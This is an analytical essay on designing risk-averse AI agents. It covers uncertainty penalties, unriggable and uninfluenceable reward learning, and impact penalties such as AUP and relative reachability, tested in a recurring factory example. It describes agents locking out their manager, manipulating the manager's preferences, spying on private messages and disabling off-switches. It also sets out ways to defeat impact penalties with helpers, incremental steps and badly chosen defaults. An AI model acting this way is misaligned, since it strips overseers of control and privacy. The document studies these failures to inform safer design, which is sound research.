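Depeweg and colleagues weighted each kind of spread separately in the agent's objective. They tested this on simulators of a generic industrial system and a wind turbine. The agent had to learn from a fixed log of an existing controller's behaviour, which included little exploration. In the industrial simulator, an agent that ignored both kinds of risk predicted low costs but incurred high ones, and its predictions diverged from reality after about 20 steps. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between low costs and accurate predictions, and adding a penalty for chance made that trade-off worse. For the wind turbine, the best agents penalised chance as well, probably because turbulence has a large effect on costs.

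Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply risk aversion to ignorance alone. Their agent maximises

(1/β) · log E_M[exp(β·E[Y|M])],

where a negative β makes it risk-averse. The agent first averages over chance within each possible world and only then applies its risk aversion across worlds. That risk aversion is of the constant absolute kind (CARA), and β = −0.1 corresponds roughly to λ = 0.05.

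The results were modest. In a small grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, an agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary one. If β alone controlled caution, the agents with more negative values should have been more cautious, so the experiment gives little guidance on how to tune it. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also found signs that risk-averse agents explored less, possibly because an agent that avoids uncertainty stays in the parts of the environment it already knows.

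In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) penalise uncertainty due to chance and reward the agent for visiting places where the ensemble's predictions disagree. One of their test worlds has three bridges over lava, the shortest of which is exposed to random gusts of wind. Without the reward, the agent stopped exploring after finding one route, but with it the agent explored much more of the map. They then used the model learned from this wider exploration to compare planners over 50 runs. A planner that only averaged over outcomes sometimes took the windy bridge and reached the goal 58 per cent of the time. Penalising chance raised this to as much as 96 per cent, although a very large penalty made the agent move too slowly.

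Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of caution about ignorance in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, where agents planned a drive from a fixed dataset. A short route through three hazardous cells was better on average than a long detour but ended in a crash about 27 per cent of the time. An agent that minimised the CVaR of its losses still took the short route when the data contained no crashes, because it estimated the probability of a crash at zero. Another agent used the same risk measure but considered every crash probability reasonably compatible with the data, and it never crashed, however few observations it had.

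After k safe crossings, the likelihood of a crash probability p is (1 − p)^k times that of a crash probability of zero. If the agent considers every p for which this ratio is at least 0.05, it must allow for a crash probability of up to 26 per cent after 10 safe crossings but only 3 per cent after 100, so it becomes less cautious as it learns. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a Bayesian agent, whose pessimism grows with its risk aversion and shrinks with more data.

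The case for treating ignorance separately from chance is stronger when an agent can reduce its ignorance. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) instead applies one risk measure to variance from both. In a simulated HIV treatment task, its agent averaged 53.9 in its worst tenth of runs. A version with a single network, which could be cautious only about chance, averaged 47.3 and varied far more between training runs. But these agents learned from fixed datasets and couldn't look anything up, so their only option was to avoid the unknown.

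Applying a risk measure only to ignorance about how the world works can also make planning harder to compute. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, ordinary step-by-step planning works for only three such measures: the worst case, the best case and the plain average. CVaR therefore needs a different method. Pretending that the unknown fact is redrawn at every step makes some otherwise intractable problems easy, but an agent that plans this way treats its ignorance as chance and sees no point in learning.

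### Asking instead of locking out

In the factory, an agent that penalises only ignorance leaves a familiar manager alone. If it knows that orders are equally likely to be high or low, their variance is all chance, so Plain scores 100 and Lock-out 99. (Buffer also scores 99, so the agent keeps no spare stock either.)

Suppose a new manager will either raise production by 20 every day or cut it by 20 every day, and the agent doesn't know which. The variance of 400 now comes from the agent's ignorance, so Plain scores 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 80 and the agent prefers Lock-out. We hope the agent will instead spend 1 unit on asking the manager.

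In this case, asking is a substitute for control only if the designers measure the spread when the agent acts, after it has asked. If they measure it before the question, output is still 119 or 79, because asking does not change what the manager will do. The score is then 99 − 20 = 79, worse than not asking. If the penalty applies to the ignorance that remains when the agent acts, asking scores 99 on the first day, the same as Lock-out. From the second day the agent knows the answer, and Plain scores 100 against 99 for Lock-out.

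*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that estimates both kinds of uncertainty and uses the estimates to decide when to ask an expert for advice. Asking about a junction doesn't change the junction, but when an agent is trying to learn what a person wants, its questions and actions can change the answer.

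### Red or blue

Suppose the manager wants either red or blue goods, with equal probability, and a match is worth 100 while a mismatch is worth nothing. Guessing yields 50 on average. Asking the manager takes 1 off the value of a match, leaving 99. Persuading the manager to want red takes off only 0.5, leaving 99.5, so the agent persuades the manager instead of asking.

Risk aversion gives the agent a stronger incentive to ask or persuade, but does not favor one over the other here, since both remove all the variance. A guess has a variance of 2,500 and a mean-variance score of 50 − 125 = −75, so the agent would give up as much as 175 units to be sure of a match, compared with 50 for a risk-neutral agent.

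Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that could rule out such persuasion. They consider an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each course of events, while already acting on it. A learning process gives the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations, and the expected reward function is

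e(h) = Σ P(R|h)·R.

The process is unriggable if, at every stage, the average of e(h) over the histories that may follow is the same whatever policy the agent adopts. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's history is only evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

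Let R_red be the reward function that assigns 100 to red goods and zero to blue goods, and R_blue the reverse. If the agent asks the manager, it learns either R_red or R_blue, and the average is ½R_red + ½R_blue. If it persuades the manager to want red, the average is R_red. A process that allows this persuasion is therefore riggable.

### When the expectation stays the same

Unriggability keeps only the expected reward function fixed, which is not enough for an agent that cares about variance. Suppose the agent has already made red goods and the manager hasn't yet revealed a preference. The agent can spend 0.5 to convince the manager that colour doesn't matter and that goods of either colour are worth 50. The reward function is then certain to be ½R_red + ½R_blue. This equals the expected reward function from before, so the process is still unriggable.

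A risk-neutral agent would not run the campaign, because it lowers the average from 50 to 49.5. For the mean-variance agent with λ = 0.05, the campaign raises the score from −75 to 49.5. The campaign is worthwhile whenever the variance penalty it removes, 2,500λ, exceeds the 0.5 it takes off the average, which happens when λ is above 0.0002. Risk aversion alone therefore gives the agent a reason to make people care less about the outcome.

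For a given history, the average payoff is Σ P(R|h)·R(h), which depends only on the expected reward function. The variance also depends on Σ P(R|h)·R(h)², which can differ between two learning processes with the same expected reward function.

This also limits a theorem by Armstrong and colleagues. They prove that every unriggable process has the same expectations as some uninfluenceable one, so a risk-neutral agent behaves identically under both. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The uninfluenceable substitute uses 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward if both parents would say banker, and an even mixture if they would disagree. Suppose the right career is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. A child who hears "banker" and becomes one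 gets 100 for certain in the original process, but either 150 or 50 in the substitute. The average is the same, but the variance rises from 0 to 2,500, which lowers a mean-variance agent's score by 125 points.

A stricter rule would require the agent's actions to leave the whole distribution of reward functions unchanged. That would rule out the campaign for indifference, but the agent could still commit itself to campaigning for whichever colour a coin selects. The manager would still end up wanting red half the time and blue half the time, and the agent, having seen the coin, would make matching goods for 99.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar case with a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and it is rewarded if that side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards. The odds of each reward function stay at one half, and the agent makes the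 swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

### Fixing the answer before the agent acts

With an uninfluenceable process, the agent gains nothing by influencing the manager. Suppose the process counts only what the manager wanted before the agent did anything. If the manager says "red" after the agent has campaigned for red, the agent learns nothing about that original wish, because the manager would have said "red" whatever the wish was. The agent still thinks each colour equally likely, so its red goods match the original wish only half the time. In the table, the agent makes red goods both when it guesses and when it has made the manager indifferent.

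| Action | Final wish counts: average | Final wish counts: mean-variance | Original wish counts: average | Original wish counts: mean-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50 | −75 | 50 | −75 |
| Ask | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Persuade to want red | 99.5 | 99.5 | 49.5 | −75.5 |
| Campaign chosen by coin | 99.5 | 99.5 | 49.5 | −75.5 |
| Make the manager indifferent | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | −75.5 |

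Asking now wins by a wide margin, and risk aversion widens it further.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain how to build an uninfluenceable process. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago has nothing to gain by tampering with it. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. A third version uses the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent cannot influence that reward, which works much like the default behaviour in a path-specific objective.

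An experiment tested the idea in a 4-by-3 grid. Collecting money was worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The standard agent adopted the career named by whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would give if the agent walked straight to her, and the researchers took that answer as correct.

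When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the standard agent walked over to ask the mother, although it already knew her answer, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both were certain to say doctor, it avoided asking and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was truly worth −0.1. In the third case, which was unriggable but influenceable, each parent was equally likely to give either answer. The standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, but its true average was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. Part of that gap comes from the decision to treat the mother as the authority. All these agents maximised an average, and combining them with a risk measure is untested.

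Fixing the answer in advance also prevents legitimate changes. If the manager wanted red goods this morning and a customer orders blue ones at noon, an agent bound to the morning's wish will still make red ones. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle a great deal beforehand. The designers could instead define the goal as what the manager would want at noon without the agent's influence, but then the agent has to work out how much of the change it caused.

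### Mistaking chance for ignorance

A design that treats the two kinds of spread differently depends on estimates that can be wrong. Depeweg and colleagues found that their split matched that of a slower, more reliable method under one training setting but not under others. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the same type of model can fit its training data well and still divide the uncertainty inaccurately.

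In the factory, a small error in classifying variance can change the agent's choice. An agent that penalises only ignorance leaves the familiar manager alone because it classes the whole variance of 400 as chance. If it wrongly attributes more than 20 of that, a twentieth, to ignorance, the penalty exceeds 1 point and Lock-out beats Plain. An agent with a bonus for exploring can make a different mistake and keep studying noise that it will never learn to predict. Vlastelica and colleagues exclude chance from their bonus because the agent could otherwise get stuck at the windy bridge.

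When the uncertainty is about what a person will do, the boundary between chance and ignorance also depends on what the agent can observe. The manager's next order may count as chance for an agent that sees only the production records, but as ignorance for one that could read the manager's email.

### Surveillance

Neither of the two conditions distinguishes asking from spying. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 units to read the manager's private messages and learn which colour the manager wants. This yields 99.5, half a unit more than asking honestly, and the process is still uninfluenceable because the messages only reveal a wish that already existed. If the manager declines to answer, the mean-variance agent would give up as much as 175 units to find out some other way.

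Surveillance can raise the agent's score even when the agent has no use for the information. Take the original manager, whose orders vary from day to day, and suppose the agent's penalty covers all the spread that remains when it acts. For 1 unit a day, the agent can read the manager's messages and learn the next day's orders. Only the supply variance then remains, so the score is 94, the same as for Lock-out. Output still varies as much as before, and the manager keeps control of the plant but loses their privacy.

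Measuring the spread before the agent looks would remove this motive, because looking would then leave the variance at 500 and the score at 74. But that rule also removed the agent's reason to question a new manager, and it doesn't help in the red and blue case, where the messages change what the agent makes. Designers could instead list the sources the agent may consult and treat as chance anything that only other sources could reveal. An agent that penalises only ignorance would then have no risk-based reason to consult the others. In the red and blue case, it would still read the messages to raise its average, so it would need a direct rule against reading them.

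### Questions that change the answer

Asking a question can influence the answer. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is rewarded indirectly when a user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to give the password away while supposedly asking for it. In the factory, a leading question such as "You'll be wanting red again?" might cost 0.5 and nearly always get a yes.

An uninfluenceable process handles this if the manager had a definite wish beforehand, because the agent then discounts an answer it would have received whatever the manager wanted. It's less clear what to do if the manager had no view until someone asked. Suppose that, of the two parents, the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banker is right, so banker must be right in this world. But the child would become just as certain of doctor after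 asking the father, so doctor must be right too, and both can't be. The same contradiction arises if a neutral question would get the answer "blue", a leading one would get "red", and the agent accepts whichever answer it hears. The designers therefore have to choose in advance whose answer counts and how to word the question.

Experiments on people can do harm even when they don't influence the goal. Depeweg and colleagues show that the most informative observation is the one the model is most ignorant about. An agent unsure how the manager's orders affect output could learn this quickly by blocking the orders on randomly chosen days. This would lock the manager out on those days, and an uninfluenceable goal wouldn't prevent it, because blocking the orders doesn't change what the manager originally wanted.

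## Adding a penalty for impact

An agent that has nothing to gain from changing what the manager wants may still block the manager's orders, whether to learn from the result or to make output steadier. Another design leaves that motive in place and makes the blocking cost more than it is worth. The agent applies its risk measure to every source of variance, people included. The designers then subtract a charge for how far an action changes the world, or the agent's own abilities, compared with some default. The score of an action a is

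ρ(Y) − β·D(a),

where D(a) is the impact of the action and β (beta) is the weight on it.

This design doesn't require anyone to separate variance caused by nature from variance caused by people. Unlike the split risk measure, it also leaves the agent a reason to fit an interlock against an operator's mistakes. But the designers need a measure that rates the impact of a lock-out far above that of an interlock or a stock of spare parts. Researchers have built and tested such measures, but mostly on agents that maximise an average, and the combination with a risk measure is untested.

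### Two measures of impact

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Breaking an expensive machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including whatever goal the designers should have given the agent. So the designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and subtract β times

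Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the agent's total ability stops the penalty from depending on the units of reward. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at which states of the world the agent can still bring about. Their measure is

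d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here s is the state the agent is in, s′ is the default state, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x: the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the best route and γ is at most 1. In the stepwise version, s′ is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in its last step. Some effects appear only later, so Krakovna and colleagues let both states run on with the agent inactive and replace R(s, x) by

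(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ·R(sₖ, x),

where sₖ is the state after k steps of inactivity.

An older, simpler measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the default state. Once it cannot return, further damage adds no penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both routes make the original arrangement unreachable, so the agent with the older measure took the short one. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer one.

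### Charging for power gained

AUP counts both gains and losses in ability, whereas relative reachability counts only options the agent loses. This difference matters a lot for lock-outs.

The factory agent could have two auxiliary goals, high production and low production, each worth 1 for every day the agent achieves it. While the manager gives the orders, the agent can achieve either goal on half of all days, so its ability is 0.5 for each. After it locks the manager out, its ability is 1 for each, so the AUP penalty is (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. With relative reachability, the penalty is close to zero and no value of β would protect the manager, because the agent can now reach high or low production at any time and can restore the manager's access.

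The off-switch test in *Conservative Agency* fits this. A switch ended the run after two steps unless the agent disabled it. A stopped agent can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch leaves the agent able to do far more than if it had not acted. Agents penalised only for losing abilities disabled the switch, while the full version of AUP left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty when they used an agent that had never acted as the baseline.

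Penalising gains in ability could weaken the general motive to keep options open, which *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* formalised. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty can also discourage improvements that people want. In the factory, replacing a worn machine would make the agent better at producing almost anything, so AUP would penalise the replacement.

### How large β must be

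At λ = 0.05, Lock-out improves on Plain by 19 points, and Both improves on Buffer by the same amount. If Lock-out has an impact of 1, as in the AUP example, β must exceed 19 for the penalty to outweigh this gain. For orders that vary by ±σ, the gain is λσ² − 1, so it grows with the square of σ.

The agent should also keep holding spare stock, which improves its score by 2.75. It will do so only if β times the stock's impact is less than 2.75. The last column below shows the largest impact the stock can have for a single value of β to both allow the stock and rule out the lock-out.

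| Swing in the manager's orders | Gain from Lock-out | β must exceed | Impact of the stock must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 | 19 | 19 | 0.145 |
| ±50 | 124 | 124 | 0.022 |
| ±100 | 499 | 499 | 0.0055 |

If the stock has an impact of 0.1, any β between 19 and 27.5 works in the original factory, but no β works at a swing of ±24. So if the manager became slightly more changeable, the designers would have to choose between an agent that shuts the manager out and one that holds no stock. The problem is milder under CVaR, where the gain from Lock-out rises only linearly with the swing, from 19 at ±20 to 99 at ±100.

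Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version for a penalty modelled on AUP. They divide each action's gain over the default action by its impact. Once the penalty's weight, β, reaches the largest of these ratios across all situations, the agent never does anything except the default action. Such a β exists when there are finitely many situations and every other action has some impact.

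Designers could let β grow with the human-caused variance, but then they would have to estimate that variance, and the labelling problem would return.

The penalty needed also depends on how long the lock-out lasts. The figures above assume that the penalty applies on each day the manager is shut out. Under the stepwise default, it applies only once, when the agent makes the change. The agent gains 30 × 19 = 570 points from a thirty-day lock-out, so a single penalty must exceed 570. The benefit of the stock grows in the same proportion, which leaves some room for a workable β, but a value chosen for a month would fail over a year.

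### Tuning the weight

Researchers have mostly found the penalty's weight, β, by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each test world and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never observed. That is reasonable for comparing measures, but nobody has such a score for a real factory. In the grid worlds from *Conservative Agency*, the agent never finished its task if β exceeded 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the run, which reduced every other ability to zero and so incurred a penalty of exactly β.

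*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a safer procedure. The designers start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. This works if some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when the weight has left that range. Naiff and Goel doubt that either condition holds, since an agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't. The procedure would also fail in the factory if the designers tuned β in a quiet year. They would settle on something like 25, and the agent would lock the manager out when demand became volatile.

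Naiff and Goel also suggest borrowing the efficient frontier from finance and ruling out any action for which another offers at least as much value with less impact. In the factory, Plain, Buffer, Lock-out and Both have progressively higher scores and impacts, so all four are on the frontier and none is ruled out.

Overman and Bayati adjust the weight while the agent is running. After each step, the weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the harm rate the designers will accept, and η controls how fast the weight changes. They tested this on a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with ethical labels on the player's choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them on qualities such as honesty and harm. The penalty was the total difference between those scores and the scores of the least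 harmful action. Without a penalty, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 per cent and its average reward was 54. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 10.9 per cent and the reward was 49. An agent that always took the least harmful action earned 35.

This solves the problem of a fixed β for harms that are frequent, visible and bearable. In the factory, with η = 0.1, a target of 5 per cent and a starting weight of zero, each day of lock-out would raise β by 0.095, so β would take 200 such days to reach 19. A larger η would shorten this, but the agent would still learn only from lock-outs that had already happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also requires someone to observe the harm, and a manager without access to the system may be unable to report it.

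### Sushi and a vase

Like path-specific objectives, an impact penalty needs a default to compare with, and a poorly chosen default can bring back the agent's motive to control people. Krakovna and colleagues built two small environments that show how this can happen.

In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt, and can get there equally fast either way. If the default is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a lasting change, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi before the person eats it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is taking the sushi, an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 when they used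 the starting state as the default and close to 1 when they used inaction.

In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the default is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the default, so the agent is penalised for as long as the real vase stays intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Agents with discounted relative reachability, where γ is below 1, scored 0 under this default, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The table shows how the agents with discounted relative reachability behaved in both worlds.

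| Default | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the person | Saves it |
| The agent never acted | Leaves it alone | Saves it, then breaks it |
| The agent did nothing in its last step | Leaves it alone | Saves it |

The sushi result is the more worrying one for a risk-averse agent, because a penalty for departing from the starting state also penalizes variation. Suppose the factory's impact is the distance between today's output and its starting level of 100. Under Plain, that distance is 30 or 10, equally often, averaging 20. Under Lock-out, it is 9 or 11, averaging 10. With β = 1, the penalty therefore increases Lock-out's advantage over Plain from 19 points to 29, and a larger β increases it further. Squaring the distance would recreate the fixed target that led Armstrong's widget maker to seek control.

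In the factory counterpart of the vase result, an agent that repaired a boiler last winter could reduce its impact by breaking the boiler again, even though the staff now rely on it. Naiff and Goel note that undoing one's effects is sometimes right, as when a robot closes a door behind it, but that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people have made decisions based on them.

The stepwise default avoids both failures because the agent is penalized for each change only once, after which the change counts as part of the default. But it still depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car has no impact. Likewise, if a batch of goods spoils whenever the agent stops tending it, the agent receives no penalty for ruining the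 batch in some other way. A better default for the car would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

### Results in SafeLife

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test, with billions of states, and said that impact measures needed more research before they could work there. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It can also disturb green patterns unrelated to its task, sometimes just by walking past.

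*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from what the agent saw while moving at random. The paper scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with how those cells would have developed undisturbed.

The results varied by task. In an easy building task, AUP caused 27.8 per cent of the side effects that an ordinary learning agent did. In a harder one with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent and also earned less reward. In a removal task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. In the most difficult task, where sources kept producing new cells at random, AUP caused 39 per cent of the ordinary agent's side effects and earned 111 per cent of its reward. So an impact penalty doesn't always reduce performance, at least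 for agents that are still far from optimal.

Turner and colleagues also tried a plain penalty for departing from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But in the task with random sources, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

The evidence supports the claim that AUP can work outside toy worlds, with some limits. The researchers evaluated the agents in the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight well above its usual level, the agent stopped moving. SafeLife also has no one whose decisions affect the agent's reward, so the experiments could not test whether an agent would lock out its manager.

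### Helpers

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty by building a helper, or programming a machine to act as one, and letting the helper take control that the agent would be penalized for taking itself.

In the factory, the agent could write a scheduling program that locks the manager out and runs the plant at a steady rate. To avoid the penalty, the agent also instructs the program to block it on half of all days if it ever tries to pursue high or low production for its own sake. The agent's ability on each auxiliary goal is then 0.5, just as when the manager was in charge, so the penalty for starting the program is zero. The program never has to block the agent, because the agent doesn't intend to pursue those goals. From then on the agent does nothing, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise default.

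Naiff and Goel explain that this defeats penalties for gaining ability, provided the agent gives up enough control over the helper that the helper's actions no longer count as the agent's. Penalties for losing ability still work, because a helper can make up for an ability the agent has lost only if the agent can still command it. This is a problem in the factory example, where only a penalty for gaining ability substantially penalized Lock-out. The helper might also be a person instead of a machine, if the agent can persuade someone to do the same job.

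It is less clear that an agent could build a helper without incurring the penalty along the way. A half-finished program that the agent can still rewrite may greatly increase the agent's abilities. The agent would have to make the program's instructions unchangeable before giving it any access to the plant, which takes planning but doesn't seem impossible.

One response is to penalise the agent for increasing anyone's abilities, including those of its helpers, but this would also penalise it for teaching the manager something useful. Another is to measure the world directly, without reference to what the agent could do. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal that tracks billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises changes in them. A change counts whoever causes it, so acting through a helper makes no difference to the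 penalty. But the designers must decide which features matter, and if they include "the manager can use the ordering system", they are in effect explicitly forbidding the lock-out.

### Many small steps

An agent can sometimes reduce the penalty by dividing a large change into small ones. This is easiest if the designers exempt small impacts so that ordinary work can go on. If impacts of up to 0.1 per action are exempt, the agent could revoke the manager's rights in ten stages of 0.1 and incur no penalty.

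The AUP formula has a subtler gap. Because it divides by the agent's current ability, an agent can reduce its total penalty by gaining ability in small steps. Doubling that ability in one step, from 0.5 to 1, gives a penalty of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 1 gives 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. With many tiny steps, the total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. At β = 25, the penalty for a lock-out thus falls from 25 to about 17.3, which is less than the 19 points the lock-out earns, so an agent would gain on net by withdrawing the manager's permissions one by one over a morning. Dividing by a fixed number would close this gap, since the penalties for the small steps would then add up to at least the penalty for a single large step.

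Timing can also hide an effect. In the off-switch test, a simpler AUP agent looked only one step ahead. If it did nothing in the first step, it could still disable the switch in the second, so disabling the switch immediately seemed to change its abilities very little. The penalty before scaling was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. This agent disabled the switch unless β was above 1, and with β that high it would also have refused to finish its ordinary tasks. The full version avoided this problem by comparing the two courses of events several steps later.

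### Penalising the worst cases of impact

Designers could also apply the idea behind CVaR to impact. If they penalise the average impact in the worst 1 per cent of cases, an impact of 1 for certain still counts as 1, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of an impact of 1,000 counts as 100 instead of 1. For an agent meant to be cautious, this seems the natural choice, and the score becomes

ρ(Y) − β·(average of D in its worst fraction q of cases).

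No experiment has yet combined such a penalty with a risk measure on output, and the combination may cause problems. The impact of an action often depends on how people respond to it, so a penalty on worst-case impact makes the agent averse to surprising responses. Suppose the agent introduces a new scheduling screen. Half the time the manager ignores it, for an impact of 0, and half the time the manager uses it to reorganise every shift, for an impact of 1. The average impact is 0.5, and the average over the worst quarter of cases is 1. If the agent hides the option to reorganise shifts, the impact is always 0, because the manager didn't have that option by default. At β = 25, hiding it gains the agent 12.5 points if the penalty uses the average and 25 if it uses the worst quarter, so the stricter penalty doubles the agent's incentive to restrict what the manager can do.

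Scope is also a problem, because almost any action has vast long-run effects, including the purchases of the AI that spends its pay on paperclips. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure should count only impact that the agent could predict. A penalty on the worst cases needs that limit even more, because without it every action would look like a possible catastrophe.

### Aspirations in place of maximisation

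Some researchers would rather give up maximisation than add another term to what the agent maximises. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, such as buying a total of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. The paper's algorithm guarantees that the average result falls within the range, if that is possible and the agent's model of the world is correct. Usually many courses of action achieve this, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria.

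Dima and colleagues include low variance in their list of criteria, along with several measures meant to limit harm. One is how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people do similar work. If human operators almost never lock out their managers, this measure penalizes Lock-out heavily without any model of its consequences. Another is "disordering potential", the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause if it tried. These criteria could be used to combine low variance with low impact, but Dima and colleagues report no experiment that does so.

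They also recommend that the agent add these criteria up into a loss and choose an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(−k × loss), rather than minimise any of them. A larger k favours low losses more strongly. They argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a protection, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

In the factory, an aspiration of 98 to 100 units a day allows all four options, so it doesn't protect the manager on its own. If the loss is 0.05 times the variance plus 25 times the impact, and the impacts are 0 for Plain, 0.1 for Buffer, 1 for Lock-out and 1.1 for Both, the losses are 25, 23.75, 30 and 28.75 respectively. With k = 1, the agent shuts the manager out on about 0.7 per cent of days, which gives a 91 per cent chance of at least one lock-out in a year. With k = 0.1, it does so on about 38 per cent of days.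 The argument for random choice assumes that harmful actions are a tiny share of the adequate ones, but here they are half.

A more specific weakness of disordering potential is that it counts all unpredictability in the course of events, including what comes from people. The manager's orders are as unpredictable as a coin toss, so a permanent lock-out would remove one bit of disorder a day. Unless the lock-out also gave the agent new ways to disrupt the plant, it would count as an improvement in safety.

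### Impact measures for language-model agents

Language-model agents that send emails, edit files and change calendars cause more ordinary side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that 15.2 per cent of runs included an action the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the instructions were ambiguous. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was still 12.8 per cent, so a score based only on success would have missed these cases.

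*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents working for different teams could do each other favours, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm rate among favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of the errors caused by a change seemed to work better, because agents could keep helping but choose safer ways to do it. The researchers penalised a harm they had already identified, which is easier than measuring impact in general.

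According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on the side effects of language-model agents has measured those effects in evaluations. Some guards also check an agent's actions as it runs, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Like relative reachability, a guard of that kind would probably allow a lock-out, because anyone with the right access can restore a password in seconds.

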